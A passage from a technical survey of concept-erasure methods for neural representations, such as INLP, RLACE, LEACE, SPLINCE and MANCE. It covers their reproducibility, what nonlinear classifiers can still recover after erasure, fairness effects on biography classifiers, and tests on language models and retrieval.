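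In experiments, this kind of adversarial training reduced a MultiNLI classifier's reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. When it started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, it caused the classifier to rely on negation words. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes will fail in similar ways. For mean projection and RLACE, the example supports this conjecture with respect to correlated features, but it does not support the claim about margins.

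Shauli Ravfogel has replied that INLP and RLACE rely on correlation and are not causal, which their developers had already acknowledged. Ravfogel accepts that one can construct cases in which INLP finds a very different subspace from the true one, but says the methods work in practice and that there are ways to test how robust a subspace is.

The biographies partly support this. With BERT vectors, INLP roughly halved the average gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell by less than six points. The tweets show that this loss can grow steeply as the correlation strengthens. Whether the methods work in practice therefore depends on how strongly the labels are related in the user's data.

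### Protecting the main task explicitly

An eraser with access to the main-task labels can try to preserve the features those labels depend on. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) identified the main-task and concept subspaces together and removed only the concept subspace. This is closer to the causal standard, but it does not provide linear guardedness.

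SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps guardedness and adds a condition. Let δ be the covariance between the representation and the concept label, and τ its covariance with the main-task label. For a two-valued label, the covariance points along the difference between the class means. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P with

Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ.

The first equation guards the concept, and the second preserves the main task's covariance exactly. SPLINCE uses the matrix that changes the representations least among those that satisfy both equations. Holstege and colleagues prove that this matrix is unique. Pont and Garth point out that preserving only the length of τ would be a weaker condition, because P could then change τ's direction.

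For two binary labels, SPLINCE moves each point along δ according to a linear score, as LEACE does, but the score must be uncorrelated with the main-task label. The average edit is therefore the same for nurses and surgeons. In the example, the nurses' average first coordinate stays at 1, compared with 0.36 after LEACE.

The two equations contradict each other if δ and τ lie on the same line, since P would have to delete and preserve the same direction. If they nearly do, a solution exists but changes the data much more. More generally, the directions to delete and those to preserve must not overlap. Solving the minimisation for two binary labels shows that SPLINCE's average squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of LEACE, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between δ and τ after whitening. In the example ρ is 0.8, so the factor is 2.8, and most of the change falls on the rare cases. The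 male nurse, for instance, moves from (1, −1) to (5, 4). If 99% of nurses were women and 99% of surgeons were men, the factor would be about 25.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperforms other erasers on several benchmarks, including the biographies and WinoBias. WinoBias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes when it matches pronouns to people with different occupations.

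This advantage disappears if the user retrains the classifier without regularisation, because LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction. In the example, both methods output only the profession coordinate minus 0.8 times the gender coordinate, on different scales. SPLINCE can still help in a language model that nobody retrains.

Preserving covariance also doesn't necessarily preserve the task. In the example, τ is (1, 0.8), and its second entry is nonzero only because gender is correlated with profession. SPLINCE preserves this entry too, so the coordinate that used to encode gender now carries information about profession. The method protects only the labels the user supplies, so other tasks that depend on features correlated with the concept can still suffer.

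## How repeatable are the results?

The directions that INLP removes can change with the training sample, the classifier's settings and the number of rounds. In one pair of studies, a few extra rounds reversed the conclusion. RLACE gives nearly the same scores in every run when it removes one dimension, partly because the program tries many projections and keeps the best. Mean projection and LEACE always give the same result for the same data, but a new sample gives a slightly different one.

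### Variation between runs

In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues ran both methods five times from random starting points, deleting one dimension of GloVe word vectors each time. They scored the results with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures how much more closely male names are associated with stereotypically male words than female names are. A score of 0 means no association. The table gives the average score and standard deviation.

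| Words compared with the names | Before erasure | INLP, one round | RLACE, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.15 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.01 |
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.10 ± 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.03 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

INLP's scores varied roughly ten times as much as RLACE's. For science and art, the p-value after INLP was 0.022 ± 0.016, so a run two standard deviations above the average would not be significant at the 5% level.

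This variation appeared in INLP's first round, before any projection had been applied. Gender is perfectly separable in these word vectors, so many weight vectors classify every training word correctly. With a penalty on large weights, only one weight vector is best, so the random seed matters only if training stops early or uses a random part of the data. With no penalty or a very weak one, the result depends on where training starts and how long it runs.

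Later rounds can add to the variation, because each classifier trains on data that the earlier projections have changed. But two runs can also end up removing the same subspace by different steps, for example by finding the same two directions in the opposite order. The variant that trains each classifier within one profession adds more variation, because it picks the profession at random in every round.

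INLP's results also depend on the balance of the classes. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2), and the two coordinates have variances 1 and 9 in class A but 9 and 1 in class B. With equal class sizes, a least-squares classifier has weights along (1, 1), so INLP removes the whole difference between the means in one round. If class A makes up 90% of the data, the weights lie along (4.6, 1), and removing that direction leaves 54% of the distance between the means. Mean projection removes (1, 1) in both cases, because the position of a class mean doesn't depend on the size of the class.

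Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the whole biographies experiment five times, including the fine-tuning of BERT. The standard deviation of gender accuracy was 1.42 points after one round of INLP and 0.66 after RLACE removed one dimension. The standard deviation was 1.01 points before any erasure, so some of the variation comes from the fine-tuned models.

### How similar are the directions?

Runs with similar scores can find different subspaces, and the RLACE paper does not report how much the subspaces from different runs overlap. Results for single probes give some idea of what to expect. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten logistic regressions, each trained on a different set of 500 comments, had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25. The different samples are a more likely cause than the different local minima the paper suggests, because the loss of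 a logistic regression is convex and any local minimum is also a global one.

If two runs find directions with a cosine of 0.25, deleting one direction leaves 94% of the squared length of the other, so the runs would remove largely different parts of the representation.

Agreement was much higher in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trained each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The median cosine between the classifier weights of each probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference between the class means was far more stable, with a median of 0.99 in both models. Any two of the training sets shared about three quarters of their examples, which makes all these figures higher than they would be for separate samples. The comparison between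 the two kinds of direction is still fair, and it favours the difference between the class means, which is the direction that mean projection deletes.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found the same contrast in two dimensions. The researchers drew points from two normal distributions centred at (0, 1) and (5, 1). When they drew new points, the direction of a support vector machine (SVM) changed noticeably, while a direction based on the overall pattern of the data stayed correct. An SVM's direction depends on the few points nearest the boundary, which change with every sample.

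Two probes can behave similarly even when the cosine between them is low. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the hidden states had 8,192 coordinates, but most of their variance lay in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can therefore differ along thousands of directions that hardly affect their predictions. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred between domains, while a cosine weighted by the data's covariance explained 98%.

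However, the ordinary angle between probes still matters for orthogonal erasure. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept and the second is almost always near 0. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) then make almost the same predictions. Projecting out (1, 0) removes the concept, but projecting out (1, 1) sends the point (s, 0) to (s/2, −s/2), from which a new classifier can easily read s. Noise in a probe's weights on coordinates that hardly vary therefore barely affects its accuracy, but it can leave the concept readable after the projection and cause INLP to run another round.

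For subspaces with several dimensions, *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses a measure that would also suit INLP. If the columns of B and B′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

‖BᵀB′‖² / k,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of k/D in D dimensions, which is 12% for 35 dimensions out of 300. In the BERT experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, INLP lowered the rank of the data from 739 by 617 for fine parts of speech. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by 83%, so a high overlap between two such runs would mean little.

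### The stopping point

Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the WEAT scores through 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. (They seem to use a different scale from the RLACE paper.)

| Words compared with the names | INLP, 1 round | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions and family | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| Mathematics and art | 0.347 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| Science and art | 0.203 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

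The scores dropped to about the level of mean projection within two to four rounds, rose again, and then fell sharply between rounds 20 and 25. For science and art, the association ended up reversed. Someone who stopped after four rounds would have reported less bias than someone who removed more directions but stopped while the scores were rising.

The INLP paper gives only p-values for these tests after round 35 (0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). By these values, no significant association remained, but readers can't tell from them that one of the scores had overshot zero.

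Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether the late fall was related to gender by applying one mean projection and then removing 34 random directions. They repeated this procedure 500 times. On average, the score for professions ended at the same level as with INLP, and the score for mathematics ended slightly higher. The score for science ended near zero on average, so random removal did not on average reproduce the reversal. Without the initial mean projection, random removal slightly raised most scores. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that INLP's later rounds remove more gender bias. They add that each test uses small sets of words, so the scores are sensitive to the choice of words.

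Main-task results also depend on how many rounds of INLP are run. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues plotted accuracy and the gap between dialects for tweets in which 80% of the positive class was in African American English. During the first 180 rounds, the gap shrank greatly while accuracy hardly changed. Afterwards, both fell faster. Their main results list a 17-point loss of accuracy for this mix, presumably from a later round. Stopping at round 180 would have made that loss much smaller but left a larger gap.

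A fixed stopping rule makes the choice of when to stop less arbitrary, but chance still affects it. Elazar and colleagues stop when a classifier's accuracy on development data comes within one percentage point of the majority baseline. Suppose the baseline is 50%, the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, and the development set has 3,150 examples, as in the word-vector experiments. The measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it will be 51% or lower by chance about one time in eight.

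### A reproduction that reversed the conclusion

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses fine-grained parts of speech to predict words, because INLP harmed word prediction much more than removing the same number of random directions did. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, removing random directions did more harm than INLP.

| Fine parts of speech | Original study | Reproduction |
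|---|---|---|
| INLP rounds | 13 | 17 |
| Directions listed | 585 | 765 |
| Word-prediction accuracy after INLP | 12.31% | 14.60% |
| Word-prediction accuracy after random removal | 56.47% | 4.86% |

INLP's effect was similar in both studies, so the reversal came from the control. Each round adds 45 directions, one per class, to the number the control removes, so the reproduction's four extra rounds added 180. The original control left 183 of BERT's 768 dimensions, enough to predict over half of the words, while the reproduction's control left only three.

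The control seems highly repeatable. It doesn't use the grammatical labels, so one table can list results for different properties and from both studies, ordered by the number of directions.

| Random directions removed | Study and property | Word-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Reproduction, coarse part of speech | 90.21% |
| 264 | Original, coarse part of speech | 89.65% |
| 585 | Original, fine part of speech | 56.47% |
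| 738 | Original, dependency relation | 12.31% |
| 765 | Reproduction, fine part of speech | 4.86% |
| 779 | Reproduction, dependency relation | 4.67% |

Accuracy falls steadily as more directions are removed, with no sign that this relationship differs between the studies, but the number of INLP rounds changed. For dependency relations, one extra round was enough to reverse the result. In the original study, the control removed 738 directions and left accuracy at 12.31%, above the 7.05% left by INLP. In the reproduction, the control removed 779 directions and left accuracy at 4.67%, below the 8.74% left by INLP.

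The output layer scores 4.67% when it predicts the same word every time, so an eraser would have to score lower than that to pass the test. In the original study, both INLP and the control for dependency relations had already scored exactly 4.67% when BERT had to predict masked words, because both had removed everything.

By Elazar and colleagues' rule, failing the control means only that the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, not that BERT ignores them. In the reproduction, mean projection and LEACE harmed word prediction far more than their controls did, which supports the original conclusion about BERT. But INLP can't be relied on to show this, because its result depends on how many rounds a particular run takes.

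Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the different number of rounds to random starting weights and seeds. They report a single run but say that other runs gave similar results, so seeds probably don't explain the whole difference. The original study trained on 100,000 randomly chosen tokens, and a different sample could also have changed the count. Some counts rose and others fell. For coarse parts of speech, the reproduction took 20 rounds instead of 22 and left the probe two points above the baseline, so that run may have reached a round limit before it met the stopping rule.

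Haghighatkhah and colleagues had more success reproducing the word-vector experiments. They obtained nearly identical results using the INLP paper's settings and its way of selecting words. This confirms the published numbers for that procedure, but it does not show how much the results vary between seeds or samples.

Their figures for the biographies differ more from the originals. With BERT vectors, the gap between men and women after 300 rounds of INLP was 0.065, compared with 0.095 in 2020. Mean projection gave 0.083, which lies between the two, so the results are too close to show which method is fairer on this measure without repeated runs.

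### RLACE's oscillating game

RLACE trains a classifier and a projection in turn, and each reacts to the other's last step. A small game shows how this can fail to settle. One player chooses θ to make the product θp small, and the other chooses p to make it large. The solution is (0, 0). Suppose they start at θ = 1 and p = 0 and alternate gradient steps of size 1, so that θ becomes θ − p, and p then becomes p plus the new θ. The pair (θ, p) moves through

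(1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1)

and returns to (1, 0), without ever reaching the solution. The RLACE game has a different shape, but Ravfogel and colleagues saw similar behaviour: the objective did not converge smoothly.

The last projection of a run may be worse than an earlier one, so the program tests the projection with a new classifier after every 1,000 batches and keeps the one that gives the classifier the highest loss. Ravfogel and colleagues say that with enough iterations, they always found a projection that reduced the classifier to majority accuracy on the development set.

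A run of 50,000 iterations gives about 50 candidates, so the check requires about 50 extra classifiers. The development set also no longer gives an unbiased score for the chosen projection, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the projection is. If 50 projections were equally good and their errors independent, the lowest measured accuracy on 3,150 words would be about two points too low on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all the candidates are tested on the same words. The published accuracies don't have this bias because they come from a separate test set.

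Choosing by the highest loss on held-out data may also select a projection that made the classifier overfit more, rather than the one that removed the most information about the concept. A fully trained classifier's loss cannot exceed that of the best constant prediction on the training data, but it can on new data if the classifier has overfitted.

Because of this selection, the small standard deviations in the WEAT table describe only the best projection from each run, not how much the projections vary within a run. INLP ran for a single round and had no candidates to choose from. Still, there is good reason to expect RLACE to be stable when k = 1, because its objective then has one optimal direction, the difference between the class means.

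For larger k, the objective still determines only that one direction. Two runs that each remove 100 of 300 dimensions could share it and otherwise overlap by only about a third, no more than random subspaces do. Gender classification accuracy would be the same after either run, but the runs could damage different parts of the representation.

### Closed-form methods and the sample

Mean projection and LEACE have no seeds, rounds or checkpoints, so their results vary only with the data. They guarantee linear guardedness only on the data used to fit them.

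For example, suppose two classes are normally distributed in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in every coordinate and true means a distance of 5 apart. A linear classifier can then reach 99.4% accuracy. With n examples per class, the estimated mean difference has an error in every coordinate, and the squared length of this error vector is about 2 × 768/n. Mean projection therefore leaves part of the true difference in place.

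| Examples per class | Cosine of estimated and true direction | Distance left between the true means | Best accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 0.9997 | 0.12 | 52% |

Even when two directions have a cosine of 0.97, the difference between them leaves enough of the concept for 73% accuracy. The problem is usually less severe in real representations, because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. On GloVe vectors, mean projection brought accuracy on test words close to 50% with only several thousand training words per class.

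Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples. They found that the variance of such a direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many random examples. Their result covers only the random examples, so a poor choice of concept examples could still affect the direction.

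Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested how well erasers generalise by using separate data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test the probe. LEACE left almost no linearly readable information about gender or profession in BERT representations of biographies, but it left some linearly readable information in unseen representations from HuBERT, a speech model. With all five methods they tried, the researchers also found it hard to capture speaker identity in a compact subspace that worked for new speakers.

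Results also vary between methods, and more data would not remove this variation. LEACE and logistic regression found different subspaces, but each was enough to predict gender as accurately as the full BERT vectors did. Even perfectly repeatable methods can therefore give different answers about where a model represents a concept.

### Checks worth reporting

- Repeat the erasure with several seeds on the same data, then with several samples. Changing both at once does not reveal which of them causes the variation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resamples its training pairs 200 times and calls a direction stable if its average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. That may be enough for comparing directions, but as the example above shows, it is far too low for erasure.
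- Report the overlap between the removed subspaces next to the overlap expected for random subspaces of the same size, as well as the spread of accuracies.
- For INLP, fix the stopping rule in advance and show the results for every round. A result that holds only at round 35 is weak.
- Match the random control to the measured fall in rank, and draw it several times. If the control leaves almost no dimensions, the comparison is uninformative.
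- For RLACE, state how many projections the program compared and show their losses, then test the chosen one on data that played no part in the choice. For a two-valued concept and k = 1, the cosine between the deleted direction and the difference of the class means shows how close the search came to the optimum.
- Train the final probe on examples that were not used to fit the eraser, and test it on a third set.

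## What can still be recovered or used after the projection?

After INLP, RLACE or mean projection, linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept, but small neural networks usually can. On word vectors, these networks still predict gender with more than 80% accuracy. A profession classifier may also still treat men and women differently, and a language model may still use a concept after a projection has removed it from one layer.

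### Equal means, different spread

Suppose a representation has a single coordinate, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes and standard deviation 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The means are equal, so the label is linearly guarded under the loss definition, and mean projection has no direction to delete. But values far from zero mostly come from class B. A rule that answers "A" between −1.57 and 1.57 and "B" everywhere else is correct 74% of the time.

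A neural network needs only two hidden units for this rule. A ReLU, a common kind of unit, outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives |x|, which the network can compare with 1.57.

With ten independent coordinates like this one, the best rule adds up their squares and is correct 99% of the time, even though the class means are equal. Real representations have hundreds of coordinates, so even slight differences in spread can reveal the class. Mean projection removes these differences only in the one direction it deletes. INLP deletes more directions, but it chooses them for linear prediction, so it removes differences in spread only by accident.

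### What nonlinear classifiers recover

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors, then trained a network with one hidden layer on the result. The network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although a linear classifier performed at chance. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained 81.6% after a single mean projection. After RLACE removed one dimension, both a small network and an SVM with curved boundaries scored above 90%.

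The order of these figures means little, because the experiments used different networks and each accuracy is only a lower bound on what a better classifier could recover. Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite the lower figure for mean projection as evidence against the idea that INLP's extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only 3.4 points and comes from single runs.

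The failure of one nonlinear classifier is also weak evidence of erasure. The INLP paper mentions that an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classifies by distances between examples, scored no better than chance after INLP. *Shielded Representations* reports 94.4% with the same type of classifier on the same labelled words.

A word's neighbours also still reflect its original gender bias after INLP. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues compared each word's original bias with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that were originally biased towards one gender. The correlation was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after 35 rounds. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since "chemist" should stay close to other scientific professions even if those words were originally biased towards men. In another test, an algorithm sorted the most biased words into two clusters.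 After INLP, the clusters had almost nothing to do with gender, a much better result than removing the hand-picked gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

### The gap between men and women

A classifier's true-positive rate for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it labels correctly. To measure fairness on the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the difference between this rate for men and for women in each of the 28 professions, then took the root mean square of the differences, which gives large gaps extra weight. A score of 0 would mean that men and women had equal rates in every profession. The table shows the results from the RLACE paper.

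| Erasure | Gap, BERT not fine-tuned | Gap, BERT fine-tuned on professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.123 |
| RLACE, 1 dimension | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| RLACE, 100 dimensions | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 0.137 | 0.122 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 0.099 | 0.113 |

In the model without fine-tuning, removing one dimension with RLACE brought linear gender prediction down to the baseline but closed only a quarter of the gap in how the classifier treats men and women. In the fine-tuned model, the reductions in this gap were no larger than about one standard deviation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between how well a classifier can predict gender and how unequally it treats men and women is not clear-cut.

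One reason is that the gap compares people within a profession, where gender can stay readable even when it is guarded over the whole dataset. In the earlier example, where women were 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons, LEACE left the profession coordinate at 0.2 for female nurses and 1.8 for male nurses. Among surgeons, women also scored 1.6 lower than men. The overall averages for women and men were equal only because most of the women were nurses.

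Erasure can even create a gap in accuracy between female and male nurses. Suppose a classifier receives the coordinate with added random noise of standard deviation 0.5, and predicts "nurse" whenever the result is positive. Before erasure, every nurse has a value of 1, and the classifier correctly classifies 98% of both the women and the men. After LEACE, it correctly classifies 66% of the women and almost all of the men.

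The gap shrank on the real biographies, presumably because the original classifiers did rely on gender. The within-profession variant of INLP targets this gap and roughly halved it in 2020, but the gain may not last if the classifier can adapt. *LEACE* reports that erasure lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the projected vectors raised its accuracy slightly, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

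The classifier's output can leak gender too. A classifier for several professions uses a nonlinear function to turn its linear scores into probabilities. Belrose and colleagues point out that a second classifier trained on those probabilities can recover information that the eraser removed from the input.

### One direction in GPT-2

A profession classifier has a single linear layer after the projection, whereas a language model has many nonlinear ones. An informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong tested how the projection affects a language model's text. The author edited the hidden states of a 48-layer version of GPT-2 between layers 23 and 24. Between those layers, a linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy.

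Deleting this classifier's direction, which amounts to one round of INLP, lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only to about 90% and left the generated text almost unchanged. Deleting one direction found by RLACE lowered accuracy to about 50%. The text changed much more, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. (The edit set each vector's component along the direction to the median value instead of zero.)

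The cosine similarity between RLACE's direction and the classifier's direction was 0.6. If RLACE's direction was close to the difference between the class means, deleting the classifier's direction left 80% of the distance between those means. That would explain why gender remained readable and may also explain why the text hardly changed.

The author first drew a different conclusion because the plots were swapped. The author originally wrote that the classifier's direction had the largest differences between the classes, while RLACE's direction separated them cleanly. This suggested that the model ignored its largest features. In the corrected post, the classifier's direction separates the classes cleanly, and RLACE's has the large differences. The author later added that the paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues explains the discrepancy.

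Erasing the distinction between left-wing and right-wing politics gave the same pattern. The author also tried moving the hidden states to the opposite side of the median. The effect can be illustrated, though not established, by three completions of one prompt about someone called Ezra. The unedited model used "he" in all three, compared with two after the median edit and none after the move to the opposite side.

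In a smaller model, GPT-Neo 125M, RLACE found a direction along which the hidden states had extremely large values, and deleting it made the model's text worse on all topics. Nothing in RLACE's objective discourages this. If the classes differ even moderately along a direction in which the hidden states vary enormously, the difference between their means can point mostly along that direction, and deleting it also removes whatever else varies there. The experiment had no control that deleted a random direction with similar variance, so some of the change in GPT-2's text may have come from the size of the edit, although the wrong pronouns suggest that gender played a part.

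### Can a projection make a language model lose knowledge?

The next layer of a language model contains thousands of nonlinear units, any of which could compute something like the |x| in the first example. Linear guardedness at one layer therefore doesn't stop later layers from using the concept.

Other tokens can also reintroduce the erased concept. Attention lets a transformer use the vectors of other tokens when it updates one token's vector, so if the projection edits only the last token, the next layer can copy the concept from an earlier one. Editing every token removes the concept from each vector separately, but a combination of vectors can still reveal it. For example, two tokens might each carry a value of 1 or −1 at random, with the values always matching in texts about men and always differing in texts about women. Comparing the two values would then reveal the gender, even though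 neither value does so alone.

Someone who has the model's weights can often bypass the edit. The layers before the projection still compute the concept, so they can skip the projection or read the hidden states just before it. Multiplying the projection into the next layer's weights makes it harder to remove, but those earlier hidden states remain available. Fine-tuning could also teach the earlier layers to encode the concept in a direction that the projection keeps. Users who can see only the model's outputs have none of these options.

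### Scrubbing every layer

Belrose and colleagues address part of this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in order:

1. Run the training text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the hidden states there.
2. Scrub those hidden states with the new eraser.
3. Feed the scrubbed states through the layer, fit the next eraser to the result, and continue to the last layer.

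Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail, because scrubbing one layer changes the distribution of hidden states at every later layer. In the part-of-speech experiments, Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, and storing the hidden states took up to 500 GB. Recomputing the states each time avoids storing them, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

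Scrubbing can remove some information that a single projection misses. If one layer turns a difference in spread into a difference in means, the next eraser deletes it. But each layer has several steps, so it can use the concept before the next eraser acts.

Scrubbing part of speech sharply raised the prediction loss in all seven models. But part of speech is a very broad property, and worse text prediction doesn't show that a model has lost only the scrubbed concept. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts that measure whether behaviour changes as expected. They also suggest scrubbing during training, but they don't know whether the model would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

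*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) concludes that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn. But all the quadratic erasers in the study, which remove more than differences in class means, backfired. Removing more statistical traces of a concept is therefore not always safer when a network will train on the result.

### Recent tests on memory and retrieval

Rupa and Andy directly tested whether projection can make a model unlearn memorised passages. Deleting the direction that marks a passage as memorised lowered the log-probability of its text by at most 0.116 nats per token, so each token became at most about 11% less likely.

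The same direction was much more useful as a training target. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned the model so that memorised passages and their paraphrases had similar components along it, and recomputed the direction every 25 steps. On Pythia-70M, this lowered the log-probability of the memorised text by 3.25 nats per token, and the model retained 88.6% of its general ability by their measure. Training the model to refuse lowered the log-probability by only 1.05 nats per token and retained 79.4%.

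This training can also make probe accuracy a misleading check on erasure, because it can push the two classes past each other so that a probe gets nearly every label wrong. On two equal classes, a probe that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, since reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy. This score needs its own baseline. In their main test on Pythia-70M, which takes the best score over several layers, shuffled labels gave a score of 0.929 or more in one case out of twenty.

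*C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared INLP and LEACE with other ways to suppress a concept in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds documents and gives them to a language model. The researchers left the stored documents unchanged and counted how often an unwanted document appeared in the top five results. The table gives the average change in this rate, in percentage points, over five datasets and four encoders.

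| Edit | Queries about the unwanted concept | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.07 | +7.40 |
| INLP | −5.70 | +11.85 |
| LEACE | −9.12 | +6.44 |
| C²U, the researchers' own method | −4.25 | −5.65 |

Before any edit, 94.7% of queries about the concept returned an unwanted document, so neither eraser came close to blocking such documents. Both also made unwanted documents more common in the results of other queries. This is probably because erasure makes a query neutral towards the concept, so a query about something else loses the component that ranked unwanted documents lower. C²U instead turns the query slightly away from the concept. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between datasets. LEACE lowered the rate by 36.6 points for sentiment in Amazon reviews, but by 1.0 point for topics of scientific papers.

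Some researchers now change the model's weights instead of editing its representations. *MPSelectTune* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to do the main task while unlearning the concept, on the grounds that model size and architecture limit RLACE, LEACE and kernelised erasure. Size could plausibly limit RLACE, which repeatedly computes eigenvectors, but it did not stop Belrose and colleagues from running LEACE on every layer of a 30-billion-parameter model.

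### Erasers for nonlinear classifiers

**Kernelised erasure** applies RLACE after mapping each vector to a larger set of features, some of them nonlinear. In the first example, the mean of x² is 1 for one class and 9 for the other, so if x² is one of these features, a projection in the larger space can remove the difference. A neural network then maps the result back to a vector in the original space.

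Erasure protects mainly against classifiers that use the same features as the eraser. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, classifiers with the same kernel as the eraser predicted gender from word vectors with average accuracies between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But after erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%. A small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

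**Gradient-based projection** (2023) is the extension of INLP to neural classifiers mentioned earlier. If f(x) is the network's score and ∇f its gradient at x, each round replaces x with

x − f(x)∇f / ‖∇f‖².

In the first example, a network could learn f(x) = |x| − 1.57. The step then moves every positive value to 1.57 and every negative value to −1.57, so the difference in spread disappears. The table shows how well nonlinear classifiers could still predict the concept in the experiments in *Shielded Representations*. The concept is race for the tweets and gender for the rest.

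| Erasure | Word vectors | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, RoBERTa | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 75.7% |
| INLP | 94.4% | 95.8% | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| RLACE | 92.5% | 98.6% | 90.9% | 61.9% |
| Kernelised erasure | 96.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 73.6% |
| Gradient-based projection | 69.9% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 56.5% |

On the biographies, a neural network could recover less gender information after INLP than after RLACE, perhaps because INLP deleted more dimensions. It could recover much less after gradient-based projection than after either. For BERT without fine-tuning, gradient-based projection also lowered the gap between men and women from 0.156 to 0.099, while INLP and RLACE both lowered it to 0.135. A drawback is that every new vector has to pass through the method's whole series of networks, because its edit is not a single matrix.

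**Density matching** again uses one orthogonal projection but tries to make the classes' entire distributions the same. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compares how similar vectors are within a class and between classes, and adjusts the projection to make the difference as small as possible. It works better after LEACE has made the class means equal.

A LEOPARD projection that kept 125 of the 300 dimensions in word vectors lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to 51.8%. The method did more damage on biographies, where keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions lowered gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9% but also lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. A projection can remove a difference in spread only by deleting the directions in which it occurs, which also deletes everything else those directions encode.

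**Manifold-constrained erasure** moves each vector separately. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) hypothesize that real representations fill only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that edits do less damage if they stay within it. Their method trains a small neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to choose how to move each vector. It then finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and keeps only the part of the move that lies along the main directions in which those neighbours vary. The distance to the neighbours limits the size of each step. The method trains a new network every eight rounds.

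MANCE can be applied after any other eraser. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table shows the average distance between a new neural probe's accuracy and the majority baseline, in percentage points. It includes only cases where accuracy on a related control task fell by at most one point.

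| First eraser | Alone | Followed by MANCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient-based projection | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread. In the first example, the deletion alone would erase the concept, because it would remove the only coordinate. When the control task was allowed to lose up to five points, MANCE++ brought gender prediction to within half a point of the baseline in 12 of the 13 models.

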